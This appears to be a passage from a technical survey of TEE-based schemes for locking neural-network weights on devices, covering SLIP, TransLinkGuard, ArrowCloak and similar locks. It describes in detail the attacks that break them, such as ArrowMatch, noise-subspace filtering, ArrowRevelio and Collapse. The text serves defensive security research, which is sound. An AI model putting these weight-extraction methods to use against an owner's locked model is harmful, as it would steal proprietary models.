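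The masks in both SLIP and TEESlice add computation that is easy to overlook. Every use needs a new mask, and undoing it takes a full matrix multiplication, as with a random mask on the weights. Preparing masks in advance moves this work to a quieter time but doesn't remove it. Saini and colleagues measured the overhead for a different lock, which masks one matrix in each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. Computing each mask's correction inside a TEE when needed took over 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per token. Storing fresh masks and corrections for the same matrices would take about 2.4 MB per token. Mixing new masks from a small fixed set would save space, but it is unsafe, since Saini and colleagues broke a lock that did this.

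Refael and colleagues only simulated SLIP's speed, using a simplified Llama 2 without attention and splitting a third of its layers between the device and the owner's server. The device took 150 milliseconds, the network took 71, and the server took less than one. The server did 1.5% of the operations, which can't include preparing the masks.

### What the proof covers

*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) proves that the masked messages reveal nothing beyond the input, the final output and the exposed weights. The theorem covers a network of ordinary layers, all divided as above, and a device that follows the rules but records everything. Someone who knew only those three things could produce a record that looks exactly the same by using random numbers in place of the masked ones. The proof doesn't assume that any mathematical problem is hard.

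A second version deals with a device that cheats. The trusted machine checks each result as TEESlice does, with $m$ random lists per layer. For $L$ layers and a prime $p$, the chance of accepting a wrong final answer is at most

$$\frac{L}{p^m}.$$

With 32 layers, a prime near $2^{31}$ and one list per layer, this is about one in 67 million.

But the theorem takes the exposed weights as given. It would still be true if the owner exposed every matrix in full, because the messages would reveal nothing the thief didn't already have. SLIP's security therefore also requires what Jain and colleagues call a safe decomposition, meaning that whatever a thief can build from the exposed weights and queries, another thief must be able to build about as well from queries alone. This definition formalizes the black-box baseline. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that such a decomposition exists for all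 large language models, and Jain and colleagues assume it.

The proof also doesn't exactly fit the 2024 design, in which the owner divides only the most important layers and the device runs the others alone. The device therefore sees the unmasked inputs and outputs of each group of consecutive divided layers. If a divided layer has undivided layers on both sides, the device holder could use its inputs and outputs to solve for its hidden patterns, which is the attack the masks are supposed to prevent. Dividing every layer, as in the 2025 theorem, removes this weakness but needs many more masks.

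### What is only measured

The evidence that the exposed part is useless comes from experiments on GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2. For at least some types of layer, removing fewer than ten patterns from a single block raised perplexity from around 10 to the thousands.

Refael and colleagues also tried to repair Phi-2, using LoRA and ten passes through a public set of instructions. They tested five ways of dividing the model and compared the results with a copy whose weights were random. The more of the model they exposed, the easier it was to restore. The divisions that left 92% to 97.5% of it exposed withstood the attack. LoRA was a sensible choice because it adds the same kind of simple patterns that SLIP removes. But they tried only one method and one dataset on a fairly small model, and a thief could use more methods and more data. Removing the same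 number of patterns may also protect one model much better than another, as LoREnc's tests on image generators showed.

SLIP, like DarkneTZ, divides a model that has already been trained, so what the model learned is spread over both the exposed and the secret patterns. TEESlice requires a public ancestor, but with SLIP a thief can probably take the missing patterns from one, as with LoREnc. SLIP therefore makes more sense for an owner who trained the model from scratch and has never released a relative of it.

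## Locking by permuting and scaling weights

TEESlice and SLIP both leave some weights readable on the exposed processor. An owner can instead disguise every matrix by putting its rows or columns in a secret order and multiplying each row or column by a secret number. The TEE stores only the orders and multipliers, and it can undo the disguise with very little calculation. The owner can lock a finished model this way without retraining it or working out which layers matter most. These advantages made the approach popular, and it did well in early tests, but attacks from 2025 and 2026 have broken most versions.

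### The algebra of one layer

Suppose a layer computes $XW$, where each row of $X$ holds the numbers for one token. The owner multiplies $W$ by two secret matrices:

$$W' = W D\, \Pi$$

$D$ has numbers only on its diagonal, and it multiplies each column of $W$ by its own factor. $\Pi$ is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, and it puts the columns in a new order. The GPU calculates $XW'$, and the TEE reverses the two steps:

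$$(XW')\,\Pi^{-1}D^{-1} = XWD\,\Pi\,\Pi^{-1}D^{-1} = XW$$

With the toy matrix from the start, the owner might double the first column, halve the second and then swap them:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 6 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input $(1, 2)$, the GPU now returns $(4, 10)$ instead of $(5, 8)$. The TEE swaps the two numbers to get $(10, 4)$, then halves the first and doubles the second to recover $(5, 8)$.

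For $m$ tokens and an $n \times n$ matrix, the GPU does $mn^2$ multiplications. The TEE does $mn$ divisions to undo the scaling and only copies values to undo the reordering. When $n = 4{,}096$, the TEE does about one four-thousandth as much arithmetic as the GPU.

The owner can also reorder the rows of $W$ instead of its columns. The GPU then needs its input in the matching order, but the output comes out right without any correction:

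$$(X\Pi)(\Pi^{\top}W) = XW$$

This works because turning a permutation matrix on its side gives its inverse, so $\Pi\Pi^{\top}$ changes nothing.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, surveyed the published designs and found that nearly all of them rely on reordering, scaling or both. SOTER only scales and KV-Shield only reorders, while Tempo and ShadowNet do both, and ShadowNet also adds a mask that the TEE can subtract. TSQP first trains the weights to look less like the public model's, then scales them. The exception is GroupCover, which mixes columns together and so requires the TEE to do a fairly large matrix multiplication itself.

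### TransLinkGuard

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, apply reordering to a whole language model. Each transformer layer, made up of an attention block and a feed-forward block, gets its own secret order $\pi$. Suppose that a token's list of numbers $x$ arrives at a layer already in that order, as $x\pi$. The GPU then runs most of the layer without any help:

1. The attention block multiplies its input by three matrices. The owner has reordered the rows of each, so $W_q$ becomes $\pi^{\top}W_q$. The GPU gets $x\pi\pi^{\top}W_q = xW_q$, which is the ordinary result, and the same goes for the other two.
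2. The block combines these results across tokens and multiplies by an output matrix $W_o$. The owner has reordered the columns of this one, so the output $o$ comes out as $o\pi$.
3. The model adds the block's input to its output. Both are in the same order, so the sum is $(x + o)\pi$.
4. A normalisation step subtracts the list's average and divides by its spread, neither of which depends on the order. It then multiplies each entry by a stored factor and adds a stored bias, and the owner has reordered both of these too. The result is $y\pi$.
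5. The feed-forward block multiplies by its first matrix $W_a$, whose rows are also in the order $\pi$, and replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives a list $a$ in its normal order.

If the rest of the model followed the same pattern, the lock would give almost no protection. A network's internal features can be numbered in any order. Anyone can renumber them throughout the model, and each matrix will undo the previous one's reordering, just as Choi's secret rotations cancel out in the published model. A thief would need the secret order only once, to rearrange the input, and wouldn't need it at all if the owner had also reordered the table that turns tokens into numbers.

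TransLinkGuard therefore breaks the chain in every layer. It puts the rows of the second feed-forward matrix $W_b$ in another secret order $\rho$ and uses a new order $\pi_{\text{next}}$ for the next layer. The numbers have to pass through the TEE to get from one order to the next.

The TEE can't simply turn $a$ into $a\rho$ and send it back. A device holder who saw $(5, 8, 3)$ go in and $(3, 5, 8)$ come out would know the order immediately. So the TEE first adds a random mask $m$:

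- It sends the GPU $(a + m)\rho$.
- The GPU multiplies by the locked matrix and returns $(a + m)\rho\rho^{\top}W_b = aW_b + mW_b$.
- The TEE subtracts $mW_b$, puts both the result and the earlier list $y$ into the order $\pi_{\text{next}}$, adds and normalises them, and passes the list on to the next layer.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes how CoreGuard, a later relative of TransLinkGuard, instead authorises the input and then passes the reordering from layer to layer. This reduces transfers to and from the TEE, but according to Wang and colleagues, all the layers share one order, so a thief who learns it for one layer knows it for the whole model.

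### The original tests

TransLinkGuard appeared to work very well in its designers' experiments. The thief copied the locked weights into a surrogate model and fine-tuned it on less than 1% of the training data. Across 20 combinations of model and task, the thief's accuracy averaged 1.01 times the black-box baseline, compared with 2.50 times for an unprotected model. For example, Llama 2 with seven billion weights solved 42.68% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the thief's copy solved 0.47% and the black-box attacker's solved 1.04%. The lock changed accuracy for customers by at most 0.02 percentage points.

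Li and colleagues also tested an attack by a thief who understands the design. The thief retrains only $W_b$ and the normalisation after it, keeping the other locked weights fixed, to try to get from one order to the next without the TEE. This still requires relearning about a third of the network, and the retrained Llama 2 solved only 5.29% of the problems.

The lock also seemed to add almost no computation. For Llama 2, the TEE did about 0.01% as many operations as the model itself. This count leaves out the multiplication $mW_b$, an omission that turned out to matter a great deal. Li and colleagues say the owner or the TEE can do this multiplication in advance.

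### Why the number of keys misleads

Li and colleagues argue that nobody can guess the order, because a list of $d$ numbers has $d!$ possible orders. With the width of 4,096 that they give for Llama, there are more than $10^{13{,}000}$ orders, which is too many to try them all.

But a thief who can recognise one column at a time doesn't have to guess the whole order. There are 4,096 locked columns and 4,096 possible places for each, so there are fewer than 17 million pairs to compare. Comparing all of them takes about as much arithmetic as running a 4,096-token prompt through the layer once.

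What makes a column recognisable is its direction. A column with two entries is an arrow on a page, and one with 4,096 entries is an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Reordering the columns moves each arrow to another place in the file without turning it, while multiplying a column by a positive number makes the arrow longer or shorter. The usual measure of how closely two arrows $u$ and $v$ line up is the cosine similarity,

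$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

where $u \cdot v$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. Length cancels out of the formula, so scaling can't affect it.

If the owner fine-tuned the model from a public one, the thief has something to compare the arrows with. Take a public matrix with the columns $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. After fine-tuning, the private columns are $(1, 0.1)$, $(-0.1, 1)$ and $(0.9, 1.1)$. The owner multiplies them by 3, 0.5 and 2 and shuffles them, so the thief finds these three in the file:

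| Locked column | Similarity to $(1, 0)$ | Similarity to $(0, 1)$ | Similarity to $(1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.8, 2.2)$ | 0.633 | 0.774 | **0.995** |
| $(3, 0.3)$ | **0.995** | 0.100 | 0.774 |
| $(-0.05, 0.5)$ | −0.100 | **0.995** | 0.633 |

Each correct pair scores about 0.995 and no other pair scores above 0.774, so the thief now knows the order. To estimate the multipliers, the thief assumes that fine-tuning hardly changed the columns' lengths and rescales each locked column to the length of its public partner. The first column becomes $(0.896, 1.095)$, within half a percent of the private $(0.9, 1.1)$. The thief takes only the order and the lengths from the public model. Each recovered column's direction comes from the stolen file, so it includes the owner's private training.

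Real columns are much easier to tell apart than these, because two unrelated arrows in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Wang and colleagues measured the similarity between columns in three models fine-tuned on four datasets. On average, a private column's similarity was 0.9994 to its own public ancestor, 0.20 to the next-best candidate, and 0.005 to a random column.

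In TransLinkGuard, the owner reorders the rows of some matrices and the columns of others. Reordering the rows leaves each row intact but scrambles the entries within each column, which changes the column's direction, so the thief compares rows.

### ArrowMatch

Wang and colleagues turned this into an attack called ArrowMatch. It matches each locked column to the public column with the highest cosine similarity and moves it to that column's position. It then adjusts the lengths as in the example and fine-tunes the model on labelled data less than 1% the size of the original training set.

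They tested it against SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, Tempo and ShadowNet. The victims were BERT-Base, two sizes of the language model GPT-2, the larger with 1.5 billion weights, and ViT-Base, a transformer that classifies images. The matching step put more than 99.9% of the columns in the right place, and after fine-tuning the lengths were more than 98% accurate. These are some of the results against TransLinkGuard:

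| Model and task | Fine-tuning the locked weights directly | Black-box attacker | ArrowMatch | White-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, images in 100 classes | 5.37% | 44.08% | 89.89% | 92.76% |
| BERT-Base, whether one sentence follows from another | 32.74% | 56.48% | 83.58% | 83.91% |
| GPT-2 Base, whether a sentence answers a question | 52.65% | 46.66% | 85.36% | 86.69% |
| GPT-2 XL, positive or negative film reviews | 50.92% | 66.97% | 94.95% | 94.95% |

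Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and task, ArrowMatch reached between 1.64 and 1.68 times the black-box baseline, depending on the lock, compared with 1.70 times for complete theft. Fine-tuning the locked weights directly, which is roughly what TransLinkGuard's designers had tried, gave between 0.62 and 0.68 times, so a thief who did that would have done better with the public model alone. The locks ruin the weights for someone who takes them as they are, but they don't make the damage hard to reverse.

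TSQP protected models slightly better than the others because its training pushes the private weights away from the public ones. With TSQP, the thief's GPT-2 Base scored 73.29% on the same sentence task used for BERT-Base, compared with 81.15% for complete theft. An owner can't move the weights much further apart without losing accuracy, since the fine-tuned model depends on what the public one learned.

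The results also hold on a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Zhou and colleagues attacked TransLinkGuard on it with a broader method that includes the same matching step. They reached 89.65% on the sentence task, within two percentage points of the score from complete theft.

ArrowMatch is an especially serious threat to owners because it needs so little access. Matching requires only the locked file and the public model, so a file thief can do it without seeing the model run. The labelled examples can come from queries, but a thief who knows the task could also write or buy a few hundred. If the lock only reorders the weights and the matching is perfect, the thief recovers the exact private weights and doesn't need to train anything.

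The obvious repair is to change the directions of the weight columns as well. Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak, which does this by adding a shared mask to the columns. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reported a successful attack on ArrowCloak in August 2026.

ArrowMatch needs a public ancestor, so Wang and colleagues accept that lightweight locks may still be viable for a model its owner trained from scratch. That is fair as far as their attack goes, but I would be cautious about relying on this exception.

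Each block adds its output to its input, so the same numbered features run through every layer. A thief might therefore be able to match one layer's order to the next without any public model. The published tests don't cover this attack.

### Reused noise

Saini and colleagues found an attack on TransLinkGuard that doesn't need a public ancestor. It needs a running device whose owner can feed chosen numbers to the TEE and read its outputs. The weak point is the correction $mW_b$, which the TEE has to subtract to remove the effect of the mask $m$.

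As in SLIP, each fresh mask needs its own multiplication by $W_b$. In Llama-3-8B, this matrix takes up 224 MB per layer in the number format that the masks require, while TrustZone typically offers 16 to 64 MB. Larger server TEEs can hold the matrix but are still slow at the arithmetic. Saini and colleagues ran a locked Llama-3-8B on an Intel TEE with an Nvidia A100. With fresh noise, it took 187 seconds to produce the first token of its answer to a 128-token prompt.

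The tempting shortcut is to prepare a few noise vectors $n_1, \dots, n_K$ in advance, along with their corrections $n_iW_b$, and to mix them in new random proportions each time:

$$m = \alpha_1 n_1 + \dots + \alpha_K n_K, \qquad mW_b = \alpha_1 (n_1W_b) + \dots + \alpha_K (n_KW_b)$$

With $K = 10$, the table takes about 0.7 MB per layer, and the first token arrives after 3.61 seconds. Li and colleagues describe computing the corrections in advance only as an option, so the attack applies to versions of TransLinkGuard that do this. Saini and colleagues argue that the need for speed more or less forces designers to do it. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe a similar choice across the field, between slow schemes with security guarantees and fast, insecure ones.

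The masks all differ, but each is a combination of the same ten vectors, so they lie in a ten-dimensional subspace of a space with 14,336 dimensions, the length of the list $a$ in Llama-3-8B. A thief who finds that subspace can ignore everything in it, including the masks.

Suppose, for example, that the list has three numbers and the TEE has only one noise vector. The thief sends $(0, 0, 0)$, and the TEE adds a mask, reorders the result and returns $(2, 4, 4)$. This is pure noise, so every reordered mask must be a multiple of $(1, 2, 2)$. Next, the thief sends $(1, 0, 0)$ and gets back $(3, 6, 7)$. Subtracting three times $(1, 2, 2)$ leaves $(0, 0, 1)$, so the secret order moves the first number to third place.

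With ten noise vectors the thief can't spot the right multiples by eye, but a filter removes them all at once:

$$C = I - QQ^{\top}$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and the columns of $Q$ are directions of length one, at right angles to each other, that together span the noise. Multiplying any mask by $C$ gives zero. In the small case,

$$C = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 8 & -2 & -2 \\ -2 & 5 & -4 \\ -2 & -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

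and multiplying the reply $(3, 6, 7)$ by it gives $(-2, -4, 5)/9$. That is the third column of $C$, so the answer is again third place.

Against the real system, the thief sends zeros at least ten times to learn the noise and then sends one query for each of the 14,336 positions. This reveals $\rho$ and the true $W_b$. The same method applied to the TEE's other output reveals the order of the next layer, and the thief continues through the model layer by layer. A thief who doesn't know $K$ can find it by sending zeros until the replies stop adding new directions.

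### Speed and possible repairs

Recovering one layer's secret order took about 6.2 minutes for Llama-3-8B, or a little over three hours for all 32 layers at that rate. It took 25.4 minutes per layer at the dimensions of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 and 100.7 minutes at those of the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Saini and colleagues ran these tests on a simulation of the protocol, using a program that ran one step at a time, so a thief could go faster. The reconstructed 8-billion-weight model solved 82.34% of the mathematics problems, the same share as the original. It also produced 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the locked version, because it no longer had to wait for the TEE.

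Adding more noise vectors only delays the thief. The attack's running time grew in proportion to the number of vectors, $K$, and a 128 MB TEE has room for at most about 56 per layer of Llama-3-8B. Mixing a random subset of the vectors each time didn't stop the attack either, because the masks stay in the same subspace and the thief only needs more samples to recover it.

A TEE could check for suspicious queries, such as a long run of zeros, and shut down if it finds one. Saini and colleagues didn't test this. A thief could probably get around a simple check by sending the same ordinary input twice and subtracting one output from the other, which also leaves only noise.

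Checking the GPU's work is more promising, because the thief has to pass off made-up inputs as results that the GPU has just calculated. But the checks in SOTER and TSQP rely on the same shortcut. They hide test inputs with known answers among the real ones, and each test input is a mixture of a few fixed vectors. Saini and colleagues collected two separate sets of traffic and worked out which directions they had in common. This let them pick out the tests, answer those correctly and tamper with everything else. TEESlice's check doesn't have this flaw, because its secret list never leaves the TEE. It might catch the made-up inputs, though it would add some work.

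The cleanest fix is to use each mask only once. A trusted server could do the multiplications and send the device single-use masks with their corrections. Llama-3-8B would need about 2.4 MB of this data per token, or 1.2 GB for a 500-token answer. The TEE could save most of that by generating the masks from a short seed shared with the server, but it would still need about 0.5 MB of corrections per token, and the model would stop working once they ran out.

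## Adding masks to permuted weights

ArrowMatch works because reordering and scaling leave the direction of every column in a weight matrix unchanged. To stop it, an owner must also change those directions. The simplest way is to add a secret mask to the weights before reordering them and have the TEE subtract the mask's effect from the GPU's output. Two locks from 2025, LoRO and ArrowCloak, do this. The mask disrupts simple direction matching, but attacks from August and September 2026 still recover nearly all of the protected models' accuracy.

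### Masks the TEE can afford

The safest mask has an independent random number in every entry. A thief who finds 58 in the locked file can't tell whether the weight was 3 and the mask 55, or the weight was −4 and the mask 62. But undoing such a mask takes the TEE as much work as the original matrix multiplication, which is 16.8 million multiplications per token for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix.

Designers therefore choose structured masks that are quick to undo. A sparse mask changes only a few entries, as in NNSplitter. If it changes 1% of them, the TEE needs about 168,000 multiplications. A low-rank mask is the sum of a few column-times-row patterns, like those that LoREnc withholds, and can change every entry. With one pattern, the TEE multiplies the input by the column to get a single number, then multiplies that number by each entry of the row, for a total of 8,192 multiplications.

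The savings are smaller in practice. Zhou and colleagues timed a prototype on a 768-by-768 matrix from BERT-Base with 768 tokens. The GPU took about 0.25 milliseconds for its multiplication. The TEE, running Python code, took 3 milliseconds to undo a mask with one pattern, 9.5 for a mask with four patterns and 7.4 for a sparse mask.

LoRO uses a low-rank mask and nothing else:

$$\widetilde W = W + AB^\top$$

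The secret matrices $A$ and $B$ have only $r$ columns each, so the mask $AB^\top$ has rank at most $r$. The TEE subtracts $(XA)B^\top$ from the GPU's result to remove the mask's effect. LoRO replaces the mask from time to time so that a thief can't keep studying the same one.

### ArrowCloak

Wang and colleagues, who devised ArrowMatch, proposed ArrowCloak as the repair. It combines a mask with the older scaling and reordering:

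1. Multiply the columns $w_1, \dots, w_n$ of the matrix by secret whole numbers and add them up, which gives a shared mask direction $v = k_1w_1 + \dots + k_nw_n$.
2. Replace each column with $p_i w_i + q_i v$, where $p_i$ is a secret positive multiplier and $q_i$ is a secret amount of mask.
3. Put the new columns in a secret order.

The columns of the toy matrix are $(3, 1)$ and $(0, 4)$. With $k = (1, 2)$, the mask direction is $v = (3, 9)$. If the owner uses $p = (1, 2)$ and $q = (2, -1)$, the columns become $(9, 19)$ and $(-3, -1)$. The second column used to point straight up and now points left and slightly down, so comparing it with a public column is no longer much use.

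For the input $(1, 2)$, the GPU returns 47 and −5, leaving out the reordering. The TEE multiplies the input by $v$, which gives 21, and uses this one number to correct both results:

$$\frac{47 - 2 \cdot 21}{1} = 5, \qquad \frac{-5 + 21}{2} = 8.$$

### The appeal to Learning with Errors

Wang and colleagues reported that ArrowCloak reduced ArrowMatch to nearly the black-box baseline. They also argued that recovering the weights would require solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that many encryption methods are based on.

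In LWE, somebody picks a secret list of whole numbers and publishes clues about it. Suppose the secret is $(3, 5)$ and the arithmetic wraps around at 17, as a clock does at 12. For the random list $(4, 9)$, the exact answer is $4 \cdot 3 + 9 \cdot 5 = 57$, which wraps around to 6. They add a small random error, here 1, and publish the list with the answer 7. Anyone could use school algebra to recover the secret from a few exact answers, but nobody knows an efficient method when the answers contain errors and the secret has hundreds of numbers.

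ArrowCloak's weights satisfy an equation that looks similar:

$$W_{\text{public}} = \widetilde W\, U + (W_{\text{public}} - W)$$

Here $U$ is the secret matrix that turns the locked weights $\widetilde W$ back into the private weights $W$. The locked weights correspond to the random lists, the public weights to the published answers, and the changes from fine-tuning to the errors.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* explains that this argument runs in the wrong direction. To prove that the lock is hard to break, its designers would have to turn any LWE puzzle into a locked model and show that a thief who unlocked the model would also solve the puzzle. Wang and colleagues instead rewrote the lock to look like an LWE puzzle. At most, this shows that someone who could solve LWE could break the lock. The lock could still be easy to break, because an easy problem can be a special case of a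 hard one. For example, solving $3x = 12$ is a case of solving systems of polynomial equations, which is extremely hard in general.

The resemblance to LWE is also loose. LWE needs random lists that are independent of the errors, but ArrowCloak's locked weights and fine-tuning changes both depend on the private weights. To get whole numbers, Wang and colleagues multiply each matrix by a large factor $\Delta$ and round the result. This scales the product $\widetilde W U$ by $\Delta^2$ but the other terms only by $\Delta$, so the equation no longer holds.

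Chiang and colleagues had also criticised the argument in July 2026, in an appendix to their paper on MOSAIC, another masking system. They pointed out that replacing the fine-tuning changes with fresh random noise gives results that an observer can tell apart from the real ones. They didn't present an attack, and the lock may still be hard to break even though the argument for its security is faulty.

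### ArrowRevelio

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* does present one, ArrowRevelio, which exploits the fact that every column gets a multiple of the same $v$. Because $v$ is a sum of hundreds or thousands of columns, it is usually much longer than any one of them, so it stands out in the locked matrix.

Suppose for simplicity that each column has three entries and $v$ points along the third axis. The thief might find these columns in the file:

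$$(1.8,\; 2.2,\; 60), \qquad (3,\; 0.3,\; 43), \qquad (-0.05,\; 0.5,\; -80)$$

All three arrows lie close to the third axis, which reveals the mask direction. The thief drops the third entry of each arrow and is left with $(1.8, 2.2)$, $(3, 0.3)$ and $(-0.05, 0.5)$. These are the locked columns that cosine similarity easily matched in the ArrowMatch example.

The real mask direction doesn't lie along an axis, so the attack takes a few more steps:

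1. Subtract the average column from the locked matrix and use standard software to find the strongest pattern in what is left. Its column gives an estimate $\hat u$ of the mask direction, scaled to length one.
2. Remove the part along $\hat u$ from every locked and public column by multiplying by $I - \hat u \hat u^\top$. (This is the kind of filter that Saini and colleagues used to remove TransLinkGuard's reused noise.)
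3. Pair each public column with one locked column so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. For each pair, estimate how much scaling and mask the owner applied, then subtract the mask and undo the scaling.

In three models for which the researchers measured the error, the estimated direction was accurate to within 0.032 degrees. The rest of the matrix was less than 0.06% as strong as the mask by the measure that determines how well the first step works.

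A file thief can carry out this attack because it requires only the locked file and the public ancestor, not queries or training data. The attack put between 99.92% and 100% of the columns in the right positions across six combinations of model and task, four of which are in the table. For the polyp task, accuracy measures how well the marked area overlaps with the correct one.

| Model and task | Columns in the right position | Original accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Agreement with original |
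|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, images in 100 classes | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, film reviews | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, marking polyps in medical images | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The other two were versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned to draw jewellery and emoji. The attack recovered every column position. Given the same prompts, the recovered emoji model drew the same main subjects as the original, but the accessories and backgrounds differed.

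The whole attack on BERT-Base took 11.5 seconds and recovered every column position, even though that model is the best case for the LWE argument. Wang and colleagues had supported the argument by checking whether fine-tuning changes follow a bell curve, as LWE errors often do. All 73 layers of BERT-Base passed this check, while few or none did in the image models.

ArrowRevelio needs the right public ancestor. When the thief used a GPT-2 model that someone else had trained from scratch, the attack placed only 0.09% of the columns correctly, and the recovered model did little better than guessing. But a thief can detect a wrong choice without knowing the private weights. Each column's best match was on average 0.80 more similar than the runner-up with the true ancestor, but only 0.01 more similar with the wrong one. A thief who isn't sure which public model the owner used can therefore try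 several.

### More mask directions

An owner could mask more directions. ArrowRevelio can't separate the weights from the mask along a masked direction, so its fitting step effectively uses the public model's values there. It keeps the owner's private training in the other directions. The thief therefore loses very little of that training when one direction out of 768 is masked, but should lose a lot of it when hundreds are.

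The researchers tested this on BERT-Base with film reviews. The last column gives the amount of arithmetic the TEE does to undo the masks, as a share of what it would do if it ran all the protected multiplications itself.

| Mask rank | Columns in the right position | Agreement with original | Work for the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
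| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

At rank 512, the recovered model agrees with the original on about half the reviews, which is chance level because each review is either positive or negative. But at that rank, the TEE might as well do all the multiplications itself. At rank 256, the recovered model still agrees with the original on three out of four reviews. The thief could probably improve it with some labelled reviews, which ArrowRevelio doesn't use.

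A low-rank mask can look much stronger in theory. Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson (2026), in *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication*, study a user who adds a low-rank mask to each of two secret matrices before a server multiplies them. If the matrices' entries are random zeros and ones, a rank-10 mask keeps the server from guessing any given entry correctly more than 50.05% of the time, even with unlimited computing power.

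That guarantee depends on the server having no prior information about the matrices. With a mask of rank 10, the true matrix differs from the masked one by a matrix of rank 10 or less. If only one plausible matrix meets that condition, the condition reveals the true matrix. Cohen and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens as some matrices become more likely than others. Fine-tuned weights are an extreme case, because a thief who has the public model they came from already knows roughly what they are.

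### One formula for seven locks

Instead of attacking one lock at a time, Zhou and colleagues looked for what the published designs have in common. They found that seven of them are special cases of a single formula:

$$\widetilde W = (W + S + L)\, D\, \Pi$$

$S$ is a sparse mask, $L$ is a low-rank mask, $D$ scales the columns and $\Pi$ reorders them.

| Lock | Form |
|---|---|
| NNSplitter, Magnitude | $W + S$ |
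| LoRO | $W + L$ |
| SOTER, TSQP | $WD$ |
| TransLinkGuard | $W\Pi$ |
| ArrowCloak | $(W + L)D\Pi$ |

Repeating these steps only produces another scheme in the same family. Moving a column to first place and then doubling it gives the same matrix as doubling it and then moving it. Two reorderings in a row equal a single reordering, and two low-rank masks add up to a mask whose rank is at most the sum of theirs. Scaling or reordering a masked matrix leaves the mask sparse or low-rank. Zhou and colleagues prove that any sequence of these steps simplifies to the formula, as long as it still requires little computation from the TEE.

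The formula leaks information in three ways. Scaling and reordering never mix columns, so each locked column still comes from a single original one. A sparse mask leaves nearly all entries unchanged. A mask of low rank $r$ hides only $r$ directions, so a rank-2 mask on BERT-Base's 768-entry columns leaves 766 directions unmasked.

### How Collapse uses several copies

Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, exploits all three leaks. It assumes the device holder has recorded at least four differently locked copies of the same weights. In the main version, the owner changes the low-rank mask, the scaling and the order for each copy but keeps the same sparse mask.

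The thief first works out which columns in one copy correspond to which in another. For example, the thief takes 32 columns from each of two copies and counts the independent directions among the 64. If the masks have rank 2 and both sets come from the same 32 original columns, the count is 36, with 32 from the weights and two from each mask. If the sets share only 30 original columns, the weights add two more directions and the count is 38. The thief swaps columns in and out to lower the count, then removes or adds one column at a time to find the exact pairs.

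Next, the thief removes the low-rank masks. Different groups of columns from the same two copies have different weights but the same mask directions, so any directions the groups share must come from the masks. Removing these directions also removes the part of each column that lies along them. Another pair of copies has different masks and so loses a different part, which lets the thief use each pair to fill in what is missing from the other.

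Neither of these steps uses a public model. They leave the thief with weights that are still scaled and in an unknown order, with the sparse mask still on a few entries. Collapse then compares these weights with those of the public ancestor, as ArrowMatch does. It treats the entries that differ most from their public counterparts as masked, replaces them with the public values and fine-tunes the result on at most 1% as much data as the original training used.

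In three runs on BERT-Base, Collapse matched every column correctly and identified the sparsely masked entries with about 99% precision. The table shows the accuracy of the recovered models, averaged over the same ten combinations of model and task as before.

| Protection | Accuracy of the thief's model |
|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 90.54% |
| LoRO | 90.63% |
| TSQP | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | 90.59% |
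| ArrowCloak | 90.33% |
| The full formula | 89.97% |
| None (white-box attacker) | 91.11% |
| Whole model in the TEE (black-box attacker) | 62.51% |

Using all four steps protected the models barely better than using one. Each combination was run only once, so the small differences between locks mean little.

### Why new keys can help the thief

Designers change keys so that a thief can't collect many observations of the same secret. This is normally good practice, but it can backfire when each version of the lock leaves most of the weights' structure visible. A thief can then combine versions that hide different parts and recover the whole structure, just as two photographs of a page show all of it if a thumb covers a different line in each.

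Keeping the same key forever doesn't solve the problem, since ArrowRevelio needs only one copy. And if an owner gives each customer a differently locked copy of the same model, four customers who compare their files would have the copies that Collapse needs, even if no device's key ever changes.

The owner could also change the sparse mask each time. Zhou and colleagues describe a version of Collapse for this case but don't report any tests of it. It repeats the counting test on small random selections of rows, most of which contain no masked entries. A masked entry raises the count, so the thief can locate the mask by noting which selections give unusually high counts.

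### Mixing rows and columns

Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger lock that mixes columns together, so that a locked column no longer comes from a single original one. It takes the columns in secret pairs and multiplies each pair by a small secret matrix, such as

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 7 & -2 \\ -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The toy matrix's columns $(3, 1)$ and $(0, 4)$ become $(3, 13)$ and $(6, 30)$. For the input $(1, 2)$, the GPU returns 29 and 66, and the TEE recovers the correct outputs, $7 \cdot 29 - 3 \cdot 66 = 5$ and $-2 \cdot 29 + 66 = 8$. Because each column mixes with only one other, the TEE needs two multiplications per output.

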